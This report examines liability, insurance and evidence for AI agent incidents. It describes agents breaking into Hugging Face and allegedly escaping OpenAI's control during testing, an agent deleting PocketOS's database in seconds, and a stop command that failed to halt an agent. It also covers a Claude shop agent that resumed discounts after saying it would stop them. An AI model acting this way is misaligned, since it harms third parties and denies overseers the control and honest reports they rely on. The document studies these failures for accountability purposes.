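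Hacking law may fit agents less well. According to Zweifel-Keegan, law professor Paul Ohm said in Senate testimony that the main US hacking statute requires that a person *intentionally* accessed a computer. If an agent breaks into a system while working on a harmless request, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone intended the break-in.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, in part by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people.

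OpenAI does not dispute that its agents attacked Hugging Face, which it announced in July. The state's other claims are allegations, including that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had publicly disclosed. IBTimes UK cautions that these are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

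Access to records is part of the dispute. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated and published detailed reports. If the court orders it to produce its logs, outsiders may learn much more.

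The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, return money, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. The penalties would total $200,000 per defendant if each of 80 incidents counted as a violation, or $44 million if each of the 17,600 alleged actions against Hugging Face did. Such penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to recover its own costs in some other way.

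### What a supplier's contract pays back

A deployer that has to compensate its customers may try to recover the money from its supplier, but standard contracts usually let it recover little. AWS's customer agreement and the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have capped most liability at roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Such terms also commonly exclude lost profits and other indirect losses.

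Suppose a retailer pays $2,000 a month for an agent that mistakenly issues $300,000 in refunds. If the contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, the retailer can recover at most $24,000, or 8% of the loss. If the agent instead took the shop offline and the whole loss was missed profit, the retailer might recover nothing.

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for liability caps. They charge thousands of customers similar prices without knowing what each one will connect to the agent. A supplier that had to cover every loss would charge careful customers for the risks taken by careless ones. But a cap gives suppliers less reason to fix dangers they understand better than their customers do, such as Railway's immediate deletions. Large customers can often negotiate a higher cap for lost data, while small companies usually have to accept the standard terms.

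A liability cap binds only the parties to the contract. Moffatt had no agreement with whoever supplied Air Canada's chatbot, so any cap in the supplier's contract with the airline could not reduce what the airline owed him.

The contract can also determine whether a deployer can afford to look for the cause, as with Fujitsu's charges for Horizon's audit data. Under DORA, financial companies' contracts must require technology suppliers to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed in advance. Companies outside finance could ask for the same term, and for a promise to preserve the agent's logs as soon as the customer reports a problem.

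### What insurers exclude and cover

Many older policies do not mention AI, so it can be unclear whether they cover an agent's mistakes. Some insurers have begun to exclude such mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One of them, form CG 40 47, stops a general liability policy from covering injury, property damage and certain other harms arising from generative AI. The exclusion applies only if the insurer adds the form to the policy, so a business can only tell by checking its own policy. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

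A broad AI exclusion may apply even when AI is only a small part of an incident. For example, if an accountant uses an AI tool to draft a letter and then gives the client bad advice from memory, the insurer could still argue that the claim involves the use of AI.

General liability policies often do not pay for a deleted database, because the standard US form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. A cyber policy is more likely to pay, but some cover only attacks and not a company's own mistakes. Policies that cover income lost during an outage usually have a waiting period. If it is eight hours, a car rental company whose website is down for 2 hours and 20 minutes receives nothing for its missed bookings.

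Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance against AI models performing worse than promised. In 2025, Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI tool underperforms. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot that was right 95% of the time when the policy began and only 85% later. Because the policy insures against a decline in performance, it might not cover a single disastrous answer from a chatbot that is still right 95% of the time, or an agent that deletes one database after 10,000 successful tasks.

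Insurers could also give deployers a reason to keep agents' permissions narrow by charging them less if they do. To set a fair price, insurers would need to know how often agents cause losses, and companies rarely publish that.

### Do duties to log and report prevent errors?

A common complaint is that logging and reporting duties cost money without preventing mistakes. PocketOS's agent would have deleted the database just as quickly with a perfect log. OpenAI had records of its agents' activity, and the Post Office had access to an excellent audit store, but neither checked them in time. The US Market Access Rule, by contrast, requires controls that can block orders. Those controls could have stopped Knight's losses if Knight had complied.

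The complaint is strongest when nobody uses the records. IAPP observes that mid-sized companies usually have policies for keeping logs but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the data. Such a company pays for compliance but still cannot investigate an incident.

Storing records is cheap. If an agent completes 1,000 long tasks a day and each leaves 100,000 tokens of text, or about 0.4 megabytes, six months of records come to about 73 gigabytes. At an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs less than $2 a month. Most of the expense is in protecting personal data, searching the logs and paying people to read them. A small firm may find it hard to afford staff for that work.

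Records can prevent later errors, though not the first. An earlier look at the audit data would have spared the Lepton operator his bill, and OpenAI's stored records eventually let Services Australia close the weakness in its Medicare portal. A report from one company can also prevent errors at another. If Railway had warned its customers after the earlier accidental deletion, PocketOS might have removed its token or kept a separate backup.

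Nobody can yet measure whether the AI Act's duties will reduce harm, because the high-risk rules have not taken effect. The case for these duties is strongest when the person harmed cannot see the record, such as an applicant rejected by an automated system or a worker accused on the basis of a computer's figures. It is weaker when an agent orders a company's printer paper, because the company bears the loss and can decide how much evidence is worth keeping.

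## What incident collections, surveys and experiments show

Nobody has published figures on how often AI agents cause losses, which insurers would need. Researchers have instead collected public incidents, tested agents on long tasks and surveyed companies about their experience. This evidence helps show whether cases like PocketOS are typical.

### How researchers selected 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. Both collect cases that have already been reported publicly, mostly by the media. The team narrowed the records down in three steps:

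1. It searched for the names of 98 agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. This produced 979 records.
2. It removed 29 duplicates, leaving 950.
3. It read the reports behind each record and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 concerned something other than people's dealings with an agent, such as a dispute over training data.

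The researchers then assigned each of the remaining 695 incidents to one or more of 12 types of failure and recorded how independently the agent was working. In 453 low-autonomy cases, a person took part in each of the agent's actions. In the other 242, the agent led the work and people delegated, approved or watched.

Two researchers checked the method by separately classifying 139 incidents and comparing their answers using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure. These scores are good, but both researchers had helped write the definitions, so outsiders might agree less.

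The search missed an estimated 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones in the two databases. The estimate comes from a check of 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not picked out. The team found that 23 of those 280 belonged in the collection. All 23 fitted the existing types of failure, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the categories.

Four of the 12 types describe what happened after an error:

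| Type of failure | Incidents | High-autonomy incidents | High-autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 | 25% |
| Someone could see the failure but had no time to intervene | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Someone tried to intervene, but it did not work | 42 | 17 | 40% |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 42 | 20 | 48% |

High-autonomy cases make up 35% of the whole collection, so they are heavily overrepresented among the failures that left no time to intervene. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS is one of these. But this result follows partly from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every step will usually have a chance to object.

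Most of the errors that nobody noticed occurred where the AI had little autonomy. For example, Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained invented academic references and an invented quotation from a judge. An academic outside the firm found them after the report was published. Even when a person handles every output, an error can get through if nobody checks the output against another source.

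In one of the failed interventions, an incident-management bot at an Australian telecommunications company kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and more technicians were on the road after each failed attempt.

### Why the counts do not show how often agents fail

Wang and colleagues state that their counts describe the public record, not how common each failure is. An incident enters a database only if someone notices it and makes it public, and a database editor then records it. Companies can correct many mistakes without telling anyone.

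Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 10,000 small invoicing errors in a year and delete 20 company databases. If one invoicing error in 10,000 becomes public and one deletion in four does, the public record contains one invoicing error and five deletions. Deletions then look five times as common as invoicing errors, though invoicing errors are in fact 500 times as common.

This problem is worst for the 152 errors that went unnoticed. They are in the collection only because somebody eventually found them, so it gives little indication of how many errors nobody has ever found.

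The number of incidents also doesn't show how many applications were affected. An agent from Lovable put the same faulty access check into more than 170 applications, and the collection counts this as one incident. Low-autonomy systems such as chatbots account for 65% of the cases, possibly because they have so many users. This share is therefore not evidence that closely supervised agents are more dangerous.

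The collection is more useful for showing that a type of failure happens, and in more than one company. It includes other cases besides PocketOS in which people had no time to act, and other cases besides the Meta director's email inbox in which a stop command failed. A deployer can use the 12 types as a list of things to test, but can't use the counts to decide which test matters most.

### An experiment on long tasks

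An experiment avoids reporting bias because the researcher sees every attempt, including the successful ones. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how success declined as tasks got longer. The study covers nine language models and 10,664 attempts at four kinds of artificial task:

- **Ledger:** keep track of several account balances through a series of transactions, then report one of them.
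- **Reference chain:** follow the changing value of one variable among distractions.
- **Cipher:** apply a series of edits to a short piece of text in the right order.
- **Tool use:** follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one item at a time, where each item reveals the next.

A program checked the answers, so the results did not depend on another AI model's judgement. The tool-use task is the closest to an agent's ordinary work, and success on it fell steeply. These are the results for five of the nine models:

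| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

A company that tested Qwen2.5-72B only on tasks of up to four steps would have seen no failures. But the models are small or old by late 2026, and Mittal notes that the length of tasks that agents can complete has been growing quickly, so a collapse at 16 steps does not describe the best current agents. Each percentage is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, so each seems to come from about 15 attempts. With so few attempts, chance could explain some odd results, such as Qwen2.5-7B doing better at 16 steps than at four.

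The first error typically came about a third of the way through a long task, and agents rarely recovered after going wrong. The average accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third of a task to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising risk of error, but a simpler possibility is that early errors carry over into later steps, which would lower accuracy without the agent becoming any more error-prone. For example, if an agent records a balance as $500 instead of $400 at step 5, its later answers may be wrong even if it does every later calculation correctly.

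Mittal also tested whether long histories caused the failures, using the three tasks that did not involve following links. The agents received the same operations one at a time with their full history, one at a time with a shortened history, or all in one message. They did best with the full history, and their success fell fastest with the shortened one. Deployers often shorten an agent's history to save money, but this result suggests that doing so may remove information the agent still needs.

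### How step errors compound

The study's main formula is short. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *r*, and the task has *H* steps that must all be right, the chance of success is *r* multiplied by itself *H* times:

**chance of success = r^H**

| Correct steps | 10-step task | 50-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
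| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would fail nearly two out of three 100-step tasks. If it erred on only one step in 1,000, it would fail about one task in ten.

The formula assumes that nobody corrects errors and that each step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before. If an agent has 99% accuracy, a check after each step catches 90% of its errors, and it then repeats those steps correctly, one error remains per 1,000 steps on average. Its chance of completing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

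Checks can also be less frequent. If a reliable check follows every tenth step and the same agent restarts from the last good point after a failed check, it needs on average about 111 steps to complete the 100. This works for calculations and drafts, which can be thrown away, but a step that sends a payment needs a check before it. The check also has to be independent of the original mistake. An agent that has confused two customers with the same surname may check the invoice against the wrong customer's file and find that everything matches.

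The estimate also depends on the assumption that all steps are equally difficult. Suppose half of a company's tasks are easy and the agent gets every step right in those, but only 98% of steps right in the other half. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, but the agent would complete about 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

Mittal's paper gives an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but its formula gives about 2%. Uneven difficulty may explain the gap, because averaging separate projections for easy and hard tasks could produce a figure like 42%. However, the paper presents the projections as following from the 61%. The formula fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, which supports the general pattern of decline, but the projected percentages are not a sound basis for planning.

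### Project Vend: small losses in a real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves. The project shows how errors build up in a business even when no single sale looks disastrous.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Over about a month, the shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent gave customers discounts when they asked, gave some items away, and sold metal cubes at a loss. After someone questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it resumed them within days.

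An invented shop shows why such losses are hard to spot one sale at a time. It sells 100 cans a week at $2.50 each and pays $1.80 for each can:

| Policy | Weekly income | Weekly cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price | $250 | $180 | $70 profit |
| 25% discount for everyone | $187.50 | $180 | $7.50 profit |
| The same discount, and five free cans | $178.13 | $180 | $1.87 loss |

The discounted cans all still sell for more than they cost, so a rule against selling below cost would catch only the free ones. Somebody also has to watch the weekly margin or cap the total value of discounts.

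Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had moved the shop to newer Claude models, expanded to other offices, and largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. Several changes came at the same time:

- The agent could see what each item had cost.
- It had better tools for searching suppliers' prices and keeping customer records.
- It had to check prices and delivery times before promising a customer a new product.
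- A second agent acted as its manager.

Anthropic credited the required checks with much of the improvement. The manager agent was less useful because it approved far more requests to treat customers leniently than it refused. This is a reason for caution about having one agent supervise another, especially if both run on similar models and respond to the same arguments.

The model and the procedures changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. To separate their effects, Anthropic would have needed to run two similar shops at once, one with the new checks and one without.

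Wang and colleagues include another trial, at the *Wall Street Journal*'s office, in which customers repeatedly persuaded a Claude vending agent to cut prices and give things away. Over three weeks it set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases, bought a live fish and went broke. Journalists testing a machine push harder than most shoppers, but a company that puts an agent in charge of discounts should expect some customers to share tactics that work.

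### Over half of UK firms?

Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (September 2026) reports a survey that seems to show agents causing harm in most British companies. The market research company Harris Poll carried it out for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. According to Decideo's *Etude Dataiku*, Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers, the executives in charge of a company's IT, online in eight countries between 9 and 29 July. Wprost's *„AI-Agent sprawl”* gives the figures as 53% in the UK and 31% across all eight countries, and points out that the conclusions suit what Dataiku sells.

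The survey question appears to have been milder than "gone rogue" suggests. Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge* paraphrases it as whether CIOs had come across an agent that went against the company's aims, rules or expectations while technically working properly. Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lead world in AI agent adoption but face control gap* (2026) describes it almost identically. The answers separated incidents caught before they had any customer, financial, compliance or operational impact (48% across all countries) from those that had an impact (31%).

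This description covers both an agent that deletes a customer database and one that sends 20 customers a discount code meant for staff. The 53% is therefore the share of CIOs who reported some impact, regardless of its severity.

The British sample may also be small. In an earlier round of the survey, described in Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*, only 75 of the 600 participants were in the UK, and all of them worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million or the regional equivalent. If the July round had a similar number, random variation alone would put the true figure between about 42% and 64%. "Over half" would then be uncertain, though the UK would probably still be above the average for all countries.

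Even a larger sample of such CIOs would not represent British firms, most of which are small. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is a much better basis for claims about "UK firms" because it used telephone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses.

The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 80% of CIOs had encountered such an agent, close to the 79% across all countries, but only 18% reported an impact. Dataiku's chief executive concluded that UAE companies are unusually good at catching bad behaviour. They may be, but 93% of these CIOs also said their chief executive had indicated that their job depended on AI results, which gives them a reason to remember an incident as one they caught in time.

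CIOs may not know about every incident, so the true share of companies with a harmful incident could be higher than the survey suggests. Decideo reports that 90% of CIOs were confident they could see all the agents in their organisation, yet 84% said staff were creating agents faster than IT could govern them. About 72% did not consistently measure both the performance and the business results of all their agents.

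Survey results can vary widely with the wording of the question. In EY's survey, 65% of senior leaders said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. In Dataiku's, only 10% of CIOs said they could reliably identify and contain a problematic agent across their systems within one to two hours. Both may be true, because switching off a known agent is much easier than finding the faulty one and every place where it runs. ISACA's *AI pulse poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,400 IT auditors, security staff and similar professionals, also found little confidence that organisations could stop their AI systems quickly.

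The survey's findings on traceability are more worrying. Wprost reports that only 49% of the British companies could reconstruct what an agent that broke the rules had done. In France, 27% of CIOs were certain they could give a regulator a complete audit trail for an agent's decision the next day. The two questions are different, but executives have little reason to understate the quality of their own record-keeping.

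### The missing figure

None of this evidence gives the number of incidents per agent action. Without it, nobody can say whether agents are becoming more reliable, or whether more incidents simply reflect more use. Two invented companies show the difference:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 50 | 1 |
| Actions by each agent per day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Actions per year | 18.25 million | 7,300 |
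| Harmful incidents in the year | 1 | 1 |
| Rate | 1 in 18.25 million actions | 1 in 7,300 actions |

Company B's agent is 2,500 times as likely to cause harm with each action, but both companies would answer "yes" if asked whether an agent had caused harm, and a journalist could report both incidents.

Driverless car companies can measure incidents per mile driven. Cruise could report its pedestrian injury relative to more than five million miles of driving, and a critic could dispute the comparison. "One agent action" is harder to define, since it could mean reading a file or paying a supplier. A useful rate would cover one kind of action at a time, such as wrong refunds per 10,000 refunds. Companies would need to record the cost separately so that a $5 mistake did not count the same as a $5,000 one.

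Companies already have much of the data. A retailer knows how many refunds its agent issued. OpenAI searched billions of training and evaluation runs and could publish how many contained an unauthorised action, though a rate from training might not apply to customers' agents.

The number of errors is harder to establish, because people report only the errors they notice. A company can check a random sample instead, but the sample must be large. If the company checks 1,000 actions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For Company A, which carries out 50,000 actions a day, that would be up to 150 daily errors.
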